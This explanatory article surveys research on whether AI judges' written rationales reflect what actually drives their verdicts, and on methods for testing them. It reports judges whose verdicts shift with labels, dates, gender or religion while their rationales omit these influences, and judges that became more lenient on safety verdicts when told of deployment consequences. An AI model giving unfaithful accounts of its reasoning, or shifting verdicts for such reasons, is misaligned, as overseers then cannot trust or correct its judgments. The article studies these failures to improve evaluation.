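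Rationales also sometimes mentioned labels that had little effect on the verdicts. When the labels gave the writer's ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% of its rationales on factual answers, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. No rationales mentioned the gender labels, and verdicts shifted by at most 6 points with no consistent direction. Marioriyad and colleagues don't report any repeats of unchanged prompts, so the gender results are useful for giving a rough idea of how large a shift can be in this test without meaning much.

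A judge could sensibly mark down a 1950 answer to a scientific question, since it may well be out of date. But the rationale should then give the date as a reason, and GPT-4o's never did. A date is a much weaker reason to mark down a story, yet Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories shifted by 71 points.

*The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani), an earlier version of the study, used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Both preferred answers labeled with newer dates. They also preferred answers attributed to experts, followed by those attributed to other people, language models and unknown sources, in that order. They almost never mentioned these labels in their rationales.

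These results come from small samples and old models, and no cue-swap test of judges built on late-2026 models seems to have been published. The closest evidence on somewhat newer models comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A separate model proposed factors that might matter and edited each application to add or remove them. The researchers then checked whether the decisions changed in one direction more than chance would explain. They counted mentions of a factor only when the decision flipped, which avoids the problem with Qwen3-235B's 57%.

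In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as belonging to a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The undisclosed effects in the hiring task were about 3 to 5 points, also far smaller than most of the date-label shifts. Of the combinations of model and factor that were not flagged as hidden biases, 83% were excluded because the model's reasoning had cited the factor. Newer models may therefore do better than the judges in the table, but the tasks and cues differ too much to be sure.

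### Telling the judge that its verdict has consequences

A cue can describe the consequences of a verdict instead of the answer being judged. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told judges what would happen to the model under evaluation. Three judges marked 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under each of four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One prompt mentioned no consequences. The others stated that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

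The judges tended to become more lenient. The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks was 9.8 points, for DeepSeek-R1-32B, a judge that writes a reasoning trace. It marked 33.1% of subtly harmful responses as unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% with the prompt about high scores and wide release. Gupta and colleagues had expected that prompt to make judges stricter. The two prompts about low scores moved verdicts by at most 7.1 points on those benchmarks, so it seems unlikely that the judges were simply sparing a model from a bad outcome.

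The effect is generally weaker than the largest figure. Gupta and colleagues give average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, but in their detailed results nearly all of the leniency is on HarmBench. On WildGuard, the average for each judge and prompt ranges from about 2 points more lenient to about 2 points stricter. DeepSeek-R1-32B also ran with random sampling on, and without repeated baseline runs we can't tell how many of its verdicts would have flipped anyway.

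Gupta and colleagues also searched the judge's 4,560 reasoning traces under the three consequence prompts for keywords and found no reference to the consequences. This may be right, but a count of zero is suspicious and could mean that the search did not work. The keywords included "consequence" and "production", ordinary words that should turn up by chance in at least a few of several thousand texts about harmful requests.

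### Fixing the evidence before the score

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests whether labels change the rationale as well as the verdict, and tries a way to stop them from doing so. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most tests used two paraphrased summaries of a document, both written by the same language model, so neither was really better. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

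The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** summary 1 has the label "LLM" and summary 2 has "TradML", meaning older summarising software. (With two summaries from one model, this is just the standard assignment.)
- **Flip:** the same labels the other way round.
- **Placebo:** a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the flipped labels first, then the standard ones, with a chance to revise the verdict.

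To measure drift in the rationale, Tapwal and colleagues took the pairs where labels left the verdict unchanged and compared the rationales with and without labels. They turned each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed

drift = (1 − cos(*x*, *y*)) / 2

where *x* and *y* are the two embeddings and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Identical texts score 0, and unrelated ones should score around 0.5. A second measure asks whether the rationale's wording is closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one.

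The reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81 is hard to believe, since it would mean that two rationales for the same verdict on the same texts were nearly opposite. The figure may instead be the share of rationales that changed by more than a set amount, which the paper also defines. The second measure gave more plausible results. Mistral-7B's rationales leaned towards the label about 43% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B's 25% to 35%, and the other three judges' 10% or less.

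In the proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passage behind each note, and gives no verdict. Using only these notes, which it can no longer change, the judge then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and the total determines the verdict. The final justification may refer only to the notes.

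The next table compares this method with a direct judge, which gives a verdict and a short explanation.

| Judge | Direct, no labels: chose summary 1 | Direct, Truth: chose summary 1 | Direct, Flip: chose summary 1 | Proof-Before-Preference, no labels: ties | Proof-Before-Preference, Flip: ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 94% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
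| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 89% | 88% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Adding labels had a large effect on the direct judges, but it mostly didn't matter which summary had which label. Zephyr-7B chose summary 1 about half the time without labels and every time with them, even after the labels were swapped. For three of the five judges, swapping the labels made no difference to the totals. A test that only swapped labels would have measured a shift of zero for these three, so the procedure above starts with a run without labels.

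Proof-Before-Preference hardly reacted to the labels, but it called nearly everything a tie, and a judge that always declared a tie would pass this test perfectly. Ties were the right verdict here, but the results don't show whether the method can still recognise a summary that is clearly better.

Tapwal and colleagues also tried a prompt that had the judge consider the same four criteria before deciding, but without fixed evidence. The ranges below cover the five judges.

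| Measure | Direct | Criteria first | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts revised in Reveal-After | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Drift after padding one summary with redundant text | 0.14–0.18 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Rationales whose wording matched the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

The judges were more sensitive to padding when they considered criteria first than when they gave a direct verdict. A list of criteria may give them more places to describe extra length as a virtue. Fixing the evidence did better on every measure, but the paper gives no confidence intervals and the judges are weak by current standards.

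The labels are still in the judge's input while it writes its notes, so they could influence which evidence it cites. If an operator can delete the labels, doing so is easier and more reliable than using either prompt. Proof-Before-Preference is more useful for cues that are part of the answer itself, such as padding or a confident tone.

### Cutting, editing and resampling

Cue swaps only find influences that someone thought to test. Three other methods start from the judge's own reasoning or stated reasons.

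| Test | What changes | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | How much reasoning comes before the verdict | Whether the verdict needed the missing part | Which statement in it mattered |
| Editing the input | The feature that the rationale cites | Whether that feature affects the verdict | Whether the edit changed something else too |
| Resampling | Everything after a given step in the reasoning | Whether that step made this verdict more likely | Steps the model would have written anyway |

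In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) trace the first method to a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, who cut short or corrupted a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. An operator could test a judge this way by stopping its reasoning after a quarter, a half and three quarters of its length and asking for the verdict each time. If all three verdicts match the final one, the reasoning after the first quarter probably didn't produce it.

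Corrupting the reasoning is a sharper test. In the refund example, the operator could change "the last day is 2 April" to "the last day is 12 April" and let the judge continue. A judge that relies on the calculation should now pass the answer. It might instead correct the error, which would be reassuring in a different way. Both tests require control over the reasoning text, which many providers don't allow, and neither applies to a rationale that comes after the verdict.

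Any judge's rationale can be tested by editing the input. In *Walk the Talk?*, for example, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

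Their full method covers every factor in the question. A second model lists the factors (which they call concepts) and writes edited versions in which one of them has changed or is missing. The effect of factor *C* on question *x* is

effect(*x*, *C*) = average over *c′* of *D*ₖₗ( *P*(*Y* | *x* with *C* = *c′*) ‖ *P*(*Y* | *x*) )

Here *P*(*Y* | *x*) is the distribution of the model's answers to the question, *c′* runs over the alternative values of the factor, and *D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They also measure how often the explanations imply that the factor mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across all factors, between this frequency and the factor's measured effect on the answers. A high score means the model tends to cite the factors that affect its answers and leave out those that don't.

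Unlike a cue swap, this test can catch a rationale that gives a reason that had little effect on the verdict. Moëll (2026) found a likely case in *What is Good?*, where DeepSeek R1 rated literary prose out of 10. Its reasoning often included praise for precise vocabulary. But replacing sophisticated words with common ones lowered a passage's score by only 0.41 points on average, while breaking up its sentences lowered it by 2.78. Scores for unchanged texts typically varied by about 0.3 points between runs, so the vocabulary effect was not much larger than this variation. The test used only five passages, all from famous books, and the judge may have recognised some of them despite the edits. It's also hard to tell whether the two kinds of edit were equally severe.

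Resampling looks at single steps in the reasoning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model after each step, had it finish the problem 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of step *a* is

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

where *s* is the text so far, *V* is the chance of reaching that answer from *s*, and *Q* is the chance once the step has been added. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for an error. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. The second time, it suspected the coordinates of a particular point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences read much alike.

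Du and colleagues then asked other models to pick out the important steps from the text. The best of the four did better than chance, but scored only about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the estimates. Training models for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. People might do better than these models, though they would have the same text to work from.

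They also combined resampling with a cue. They gave a small Qwen3 model 100 accounts of personal disputes in which most readers had blamed the author, along with a hint that the author was not to blame. The model said the author was not to blame 95% of the time with the hint, compared with 37% without it. The share of responses with at least one step that noticeably changed the likely answer fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. In most cases, then, the hint had settled the answer before the reasoning began, including in some responses that openly discussed the hint.

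A step can score zero even though the answer depends on it. If a model would always work out a certain subtotal, writing it down doesn't change the odds of the final answer.

### How much an omission matters

One reply to the cue-swap results is that leaving out one influence doesn't make the other reasons false. In the invented test, swapping the labels didn't change the verdict on 132 of the 200 pairs, and the result is no evidence against the reasons given for those. Even where the label changed the verdict, the judge may have described real strengths and weaknesses of the answers.

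That point defends the truth of the statements better than it defends the rationale as an explanation. When a verdict follows the label, the judge gives reasons for choosing answer 1 in one run and answer 2 in the other, although the texts are the same. Both sets of reasons may be accurate, but they can't have decided between the answers. In the loan example from Arcuschin and colleagues, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, even though the ratio was identical.

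How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone looking for mistakes in an answer can use an incomplete rationale, because they can check each claim in it. But someone trying to predict how the judge will treat the next answer needs to know what moves the verdict, and the rationale may omit that. Marking a rationale against reference reasons, which the next section covers, helps more with finding mistakes than with predicting verdicts.

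Reasoning also seems to be more informative when a model can't do the task without it. Du and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting this, and their own results are consistent with it. On easy maths problems, many responses contained no step that noticeably changed the likely answer, while on hard competition problems nearly all contained at least one. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that reasoning can be necessary for a decision, but point out that it may still leave out some of what the model used. A judge that has to work through a calculation will probably show most of it, but could still leave out that the answer's confident tone made the judge less inclined to look for errors.

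This suggests that rationales deserve more trust when the judge checks a proof or a date than when it picks the better of two stories. Operators who have compared their judge's verdicts with and without reasoning on labelled items already have some evidence of how much the reasoning affects its verdicts. The reasoning is changing verdicts if the two modes disagree more often than repeated runs of the same mode do. When the modes nearly always agree, the judge could have reached the same verdicts without the reasoning, so the rationale is a weaker guide to how it reached them.

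## Checking whether a correct verdict rests on the right reasons

Unlike a cue swap, marking a rationale against reference reasons doesn't require rerunning the judge. An operator needs only the stored text and a key, and can therefore mark rationales for verdicts that are months old. However, this method doesn't test faithfulness.

Rationales are hard to mark without a key because a rationale usually fits its verdict, whether the verdict is right or wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of twelve AI judges with people's preferences between pairs of answers. In one test, people read a judge's rationale without seeing the question or the answers, and said which answer it favoured. Where the judge had disagreed with the human preference, these readers named the judge's choice for 87% of the rationales and the human choice for 2%.

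Asking a model whether the stated reasons are correct does not help much either. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tried this on explanations of denied requests, for which an exact check was available. Three models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. In random pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful explanation, the faithful one had the higher rating only 54% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

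Two of the three models did better when asked the more specific question of whether acting on the explanation would get the request allowed. GPT-6 Luna separated good explanations from bad ones 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 92% of the time, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 67%.

Reference reasons give the second model, or meta-judge, specific points to check for. Two studies from February 2026 developed this kind of marking for judges that pick the better of two answers.

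### Passing or failing a whole rationale

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a user who writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One reply sympathises and gives three pieces of advice as bullet points. The other explains that anxiety about public speaking involves the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but its rationale praises the bulleted list for being easy to scan. The reference reasons are that the sympathetic reply is kind and the other is clinical and insensitive. If the judge's rationale is faithful, the judge might well have chosen the clinical reply had it contained the bullet points.

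The meta-judge, Gemini-3-Pro, marks each rationale in three stages:

1. It reads the reference reasons and picks out the factors that decided between the two answers, ignoring general remarks.
2. It checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly names those factors. Different wording is fine, but "A is more detailed than B" is too vague.
3. It passes or fails the rationale. A rationale also fails if it invents a fault or contradicts the reference reasons.

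Spurious correctness is then

*S* = *M* / *K*

where *K* is the number of correct verdicts and *M* is the number of those whose rationale failed. The share of all items on which both the verdict and the rationale are right equals accuracy × (1 − *S*).

Lai and colleagues compared two judges on HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs with human preferences and comments. Qwen3-14B chose correctly on 74.1% of pairs, and RRM-32B, a model built for judging, on 74.7%. Their spurious correctness was 40.0% and 59.0%. So Qwen3-14B gave the right verdict with the right reasons on 44.5% of pairs and RRM-32B on only 30.6%, a difference that the accuracy figures hide completely. (The two judges also had very different effects when Lai and colleagues trained a model on their verdicts.)

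Despite its name, spurious correctness describes only the text of the rationale, which may not reflect why the judge reached its verdict. A judge might choose a reply for its kindness and then cite its bullet points in the rationale.

### Counting the human reasons that a judge finds

A pass or fail doesn't show how much of the human reasoning a rationale contains. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, counted single reasons instead. They call their measure rationale consistency, and it works as follows:

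1. GPT-5 splits the human comments on a HelpSteer3 pair into separate points. It keeps specific faults, merges duplicates, and drops vague or conflicting remarks. The final set has 1,000 pairs with 3 to 7 points each, or 4.4 on average.
2. The judge lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict.
3. A meta-judge compares the human points with the judge's reasons and scores each match from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully matched).
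4. A program pairs human points with judge's reasons so that each appears at most once and the total score is as high as possible.

For one pair of answers, the total is

*S*ₖ = max over pairings *π* of Σ *s*ᵢⱼ

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the score for matching human point *i* with the judge's reason *j*. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that the judge recovers:

*RC* = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ₖ / *h*ₖ

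Here *N* is the number of answer pairs and *h*ₖ is the number of human points for pair *k*. The one-to-one rule stops a judge from getting credit for several human points with one broad reason, such as "Answer A ignores the instructions".

In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for short advertisements for "Tips", with a limit of 100 and the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. People preferred answer B, and o3 and o3-mini also chose it.

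| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product name | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |
| Score | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0/4 = 0 |

The last human reason is a fault in the better answer, and o3 gets credit for noticing it. o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clearly separated options and its heading, which described the advertisements as "Under 100 Characters". It did not notice that A broke the limit. o3-mini might have rated an answer with the same heading but longer advertisements just as highly.

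Over the whole set, o3-mini scored nearly 50% lower than o3, although their accuracy was similar. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4.

That figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The meta-judge had instructions to match strictly and prefer low scores. A judge that gives five reasons can't match every point in a key that lists six or seven. The key also lists only faults, so a judge may get no credit for a sound reason that describes a strength.

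Naming every human reason is also harder than naming the deciding one. *RightDiff* (2026) used a rebuilt version of HelpSteer3 to measure both for the same prompted judge. The judge recovered 42.1% of the main human reasons. Its spurious correctness was 27.6%, so most of its correct verdicts came with an acceptable rationale.

Without the limit of five reasons, a judge could raise its score by listing everything it can think of. *EnGRICH* (2026) therefore uses a version that also counts the judge's unmatched reasons:

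*F*₁ = 2*M* / (*a* + *h*)

Here *M* is the total match score, *a* is the number of reasons the judge gave and *h* is the number in the key. If a judge gives twelve reasons and four of them match the four in the key, it has recovered 100% of the key, but its *F*₁ is only 8/16 = 0.5. If o3 gave exactly five reasons in the advertisement example, its *F*₁ would be 6/9 = 0.67. The drawback is that a valid reason the human readers left out now lowers the judge's score, whereas previously it had no effect.

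### Reasoning models usually give better reasons

Lai and colleagues tested four models in versions with and without a reasoning trace. The table shows the results on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Accuracy, no trace | Accuracy, with trace | Spurious correctness, no trace | Spurious correctness, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 76.0% | 20.5% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 79.9% | 15.7% | 12.5% |
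| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% | 72.5% | 44.8% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% | 77.5% | 24.9% | 29.5% |

GPT-5 scored 1.5 points lower on accuracy with reasoning, but the share of pairs with both a right verdict and the right reasons rose from 61.5% to 67.1%. An operator who looked only at accuracy would see no reason to pay for the reasoning. The gain matters if people act on the rationales, for example by sending them to whoever has to fix the answer.

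DeepSeek-V3.2, by contrast, became more accurate but gave worse rationales. This is probably not a fluke of one dataset, because its spurious correctness also rose on the other two datasets that Lai and colleagues used, from 13.9% to 18.9% on RewardBench 2 and from 24.0% to 26.2% on PPE-Preference. They conclude that reasoning reduces spurious correctness, but this is true of only three of the four models, and they don't explain the exception.

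The two versions of a model can also differ in more than the reasoning trace. The two Qwen3-4B versions, for instance, are separate releases with different training. An operator who compares direct and reasoned verdicts on labelled items can grade the rationales from both modes at the same time instead of relying on these averages.

### How good the keys are

In *R-Align*, Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons, marked the rationales, and was also one of the judges tested. It had the lowest spurious correctness on all three collections. On PPE-Preference, it chose correctly on only 62.7% of pairs, fewer than Qwen3-14B, but its spurious correctness was 1.6%, compared with 36.9% for Qwen3-14B. Some of that gap is probably because Gemini-3-Pro gave better marks to rationales worded like its own, so its scores should not count in a ranking.

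GPT-5 with reasoning, which comes from a different company than Gemini, came second on all three collections. This suggests that the marks reflect more than resemblance to Gemini.

The quality of the key also differs between collections. For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro merged the comments of three people and had instructions to treat their findings as true. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference record only which answer is better, so Gemini-3-Pro saw the correct verdict and had to find reasons for it. On 37% of the PPE-Preference pairs, it was justifying a verdict that it did not reach when it acted as a judge. It also had instructions to fall back on tone, brevity or formatting if it found no important difference, so the key could list bullet points as the right reason.

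Human rationales have gaps too. One annotator wrote each human rationale for *PRIMEAPE*, and they average about 30 words. Mikhailov and colleagues warn that these may omit other valid reasons, and they regard comparing the reasoning in two free texts as an open problem. Suppose an answer has a wrong date and a wrong price, and the human rationale mentions only the date. A judge that rejects the answer because of the price has given a valid reason but will lose points on both measures.

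Lai and colleagues accept this objection in principle but argue that it matters little in practice. They say that strong models have low spurious correctness, so the reasons behind a good preference must be fairly objective. This argument is reasonable for HelpSteer3, where people supplied the reasons. It is weaker for the other collections, since strong models may produce similar justifications when they see the same pair. The argument also seems more plausible for factual errors than for matters of taste, such as which of two stories is better.

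Each study also checked part of its method by hand:

| | What people checked | Result | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Align* | The marks on 53 rationales from Qwen3-14B's correct HelpSteer3 verdicts | *F*₁ of 0.90 between Gemini-3-Pro and the human marks | Whether the reference reasons are right or complete |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | The splitting of human comments into points in 93 cases | The points were faithful to the comments | Whether the meta-judge matches points as people would |

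The meta-judge's *F*₁ of 0.90 combines the share of its passes that people agreed with and the share of people's passes that it found. About 60% of Qwen3-14B's rationales deserved a pass according to Gemini-3-Pro. If the same was true of the sample, a meta-judge that passed everything would score 0.75. The marking was clearly better than that, but 53 rationales from one judge can't show how well it works on other judges' rationales.

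Wang and colleagues tested the matching with two meta-judges, an ordinary Qwen3 model and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which gave the judges almost identical scores (*R*² = 0.983). They also had people annotate 350 pairs of creative writing and kept the 207 on which three annotators agreed. The judges ranked similarly on this set and on HelpSteer3, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

Both results show that the measure is stable, but not that it is accurate. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models scored the quality of legal reasoning and agreed with each other more than the three human annotators agreed among themselves. But each model's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. The matching in Wang and colleagues' study is probably more accurate than those scores suggest, because matching two short statements is easier than scoring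 legal reasoning, and the human scores were noisy. Having people mark a few hundred matches would settle whether the matching is accurate.

### Planting the error

A tester who puts an error into an answer knows in advance the right reason for marking that answer down. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* does this with questions that have known answers. GPT-4o wrote a flawed version of each correct answer with one of four kinds of error: a fabricated fact, a reversed logical relationship, an overclaim, or the omission of a condition that the answer needs. Each kind of error has 523 pairs of correct and flawed answers.

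Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded 100 rationales for correct verdicts from each of seven judges. It was given both answers, which one was wrong, and the kind of error. A rationale passed only if it pointed out the specific planted error. Of the 700 rationales, 622 passed, and the other 78 put spurious correctness at 11%.

One person checked 120 of these marks, including all 78 fails. The person overturned 10 of the fails, 6 of them for missing conditions, and none of the 42 passes. Correcting those 10 marks gives 632 passes out of 700 and a spurious correctness just under 10%. The checker could see Claude Sonnet 4.6's marks, though, which makes agreement more likely.

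A low figure is unsurprising in this set-up. If two answers differ mainly in one error, a judge that picks the right answer has probably detected that error. Real pairs of answers differ in many ways, so a judge can more easily pick the right answer for the wrong reasons.

On a harder subset, the 245 pairs that at least one judge got wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 named the error in 91.7% of the marked rationales (confidence interval 75% to 100%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 44.4% (11% to 78%). These percentages appear to come from only 4 to 13 rationales per judge, which is too few to rank the judges.

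The subset also shows why spurious correctness should not be reported alone. GPT-4o-mini named the error in 75% of its marked rationales, but it gave so few correct verdicts that it had both the right verdict and the right reason for an estimated 20% of all pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two figures were 86% and 77%.

Another weakness of planted errors is that the results depend on which model writes them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers for 200 of the questions, the judges' accuracy on fabricated facts fell by 22 to 40 points, even though an automatic check rated the two sets as equally subtle. The judges' ranking on fabricated facts stayed the same. An operator can therefore use planted errors to compare judges, but the percentages may not hold for real traffic.

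In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used the method on newer models and a more technical task. They took 32 programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow and planted defects, such as a reversed sign, that let the program run but made the physics wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash read the code, ran their own tests, and decided whether each program was valid. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared their explanations with the original and altered code, but only for the roughly 120 cases per setting in which they had correctly called a program invalid.

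| Judge, with high reasoning effort | Named none of the planted defects | Made a false claim about the code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 3.2% |

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash (with its reasoning off) detected that the simulation produced invalid numbers and attributed them to the calculation of a shock wave's speed. That calculation was correct, and the cause was a reversed sign elsewhere. The verdict was right, but a programmer who followed the explanation would have changed the wrong line.

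The newer model's results are much better, which suggests that the high rates in *R-Align* may overstate the problem for current judges, since those rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier. This remains uncertain, because a program with a planted defect has a definite cause of failure and most pairs of chatbot answers do not. An expert who marked 20 of the explanations agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 19 cases on whether the explanation named a real defect, and in 18 on whether it made a false claim. In both disagreements about false claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro had flagged one in Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanation and the expert had not, so the 21% may be slightly too high.

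Testers can also plant errors in the reasoning to check whether the meta-judge reads it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) corrupts steps in correct mathematical solutions but leaves the final answer unchanged. Since the answer is still correct, a meta-judge that rejects such a solution must have detected the bad step. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) similarly inserts known errors into valid reasoning about software vulnerabilities.

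An operator can build a small test of this kind from one verdict. In the refund example, the judge correctly failed an answer that gave 12 April as the last day instead of 2 April. The invented rationales below all come with that verdict, so a meta-judge that checks only the verdict will treat them alike.

| Rationale shown to the meta-judge | Correct mark | What a wrong mark would suggest |
|---|---|---|
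| "The last day is 2 April, not 12 April." | Pass | It can't match an obvious reason |
| "The answer gives the customer ten days too many." | Pass | It wants the same wording as the key |
| "The answer is inaccurate." | Fail | It accepts vague reasons |
| "The answer does not greet the customer by name." | Fail | It accepts any true criticism |
| "The policy allows 14 days, so the last day is 17 March." | Fail | It doesn't check the reason against the policy |

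The reworded pass is worth including because a meta-judge that is too strict makes the judge look worse than it is. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, all ten errors that the human checker found were good rationales that the meta-judge had failed.

Once the meta-judge handles such cases, the precision of the result depends on the number of rationales. With 100 correct verdicts and 11 failed rationales, the standard error is √(0.11 × 0.89 / 100), or 3.1 points, so the true failure rate is probably between 5% and 17%. That is precise enough to distinguish a judge like Qwen3-14B, at 40%, from one like GPT-5 with reasoning, at about 12%. Distinguishing 12% from 15% would take well over a thousand correct verdicts from each judge.

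## What a human checker should see, and in what order

A person who checks a judge's verdict usually sees the item, the verdict and the rationale on one screen. The rationale may help them notice something, or it may only make them more likely to agree. Both effects raise accuracy when the judge is right, so you can't tell them apart from overall accuracy. When the judge is wrong, the checker will reject more verdicts if the rationale helps them check, and fewer if it only makes them agree more often.

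### Critiques that helped people find faults

Early experiments were encouraging. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave model-written critiques to people looking for flaws in answers. These people reported more flaws than people working alone, took little extra time, and rated the answers lower. They edited only 15% of the model critiques they used. Reports of minor flaws rose most, but reports of serious flaws also rose.

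OpenAI then trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review code with and without its comments. Other contractors, given a description of a known bug, rated the reviews. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments missed fewer serious problems than those working alone, but reported more trivial or invented bugs. They reported fewer of these than CriticGPT did by itself, since they often deleted some of its comments.

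McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a comparably low rating only 6% of the time. Some of this gap probably comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Nobody independently established whether the problems were real, so the reviewers who saw critiques may have been finding more faults or just accepting more criticism.

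A judge's rationale also differs from a critique, which directs attention to possible faults and so mainly helps the checker catch bad answers they would have passed. The rationale for a passing verdict gives the checker reasons to stop looking for faults.

### Explanations that made people more confident

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The students chose a panel, saw the AI's choice, and then saw an explanation, either in writing or as a heat map of the picture. They could change their answer after each step.

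| | Before any AI help | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The answer improved the students' accuracy, while the explanation improved only their confidence. If they had seen both at once, the explanation might have seemed responsible for the whole gain.

Cohen and colleagues found the opposite with written logic questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance test. They divided 80 students into four groups. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was right on six of the ten questions.

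| What students saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the AI's explanations increased agreement and also led the students to correct more of its mistakes, though they still failed to correct over half of them. The result rests on only four AI mistakes, so another set of questions might give a different result.

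Checkers' own opinions are a poor guide to whether explanations help. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that summarises a judge's behaviour as rules. For example, one rule might be that the judge calls a request harmful because it mentions making a weapon, despite a video game context. Eighteen IBM staff saw either these rules or rules from an older method, then predicted the judge's verdicts on ten prompts.

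The group with the new rules found them more useful (*p* = 0.04), but predicted 60% of the verdicts correctly, compared with 58% in the other group. If the groups were equal in size, they differed by about two predictions out of 90. The study had no group without rules, so we can't tell whether either method helped. The rules may have been part of the problem. On the dataset that supplied the prompts, they matched the verdicts of the two judges that Gajcin and colleagues studied only 74% and 60% of the time, so even someone who applied them perfectly would have made many wrong predictions.

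### Showing the evidence without the verdict

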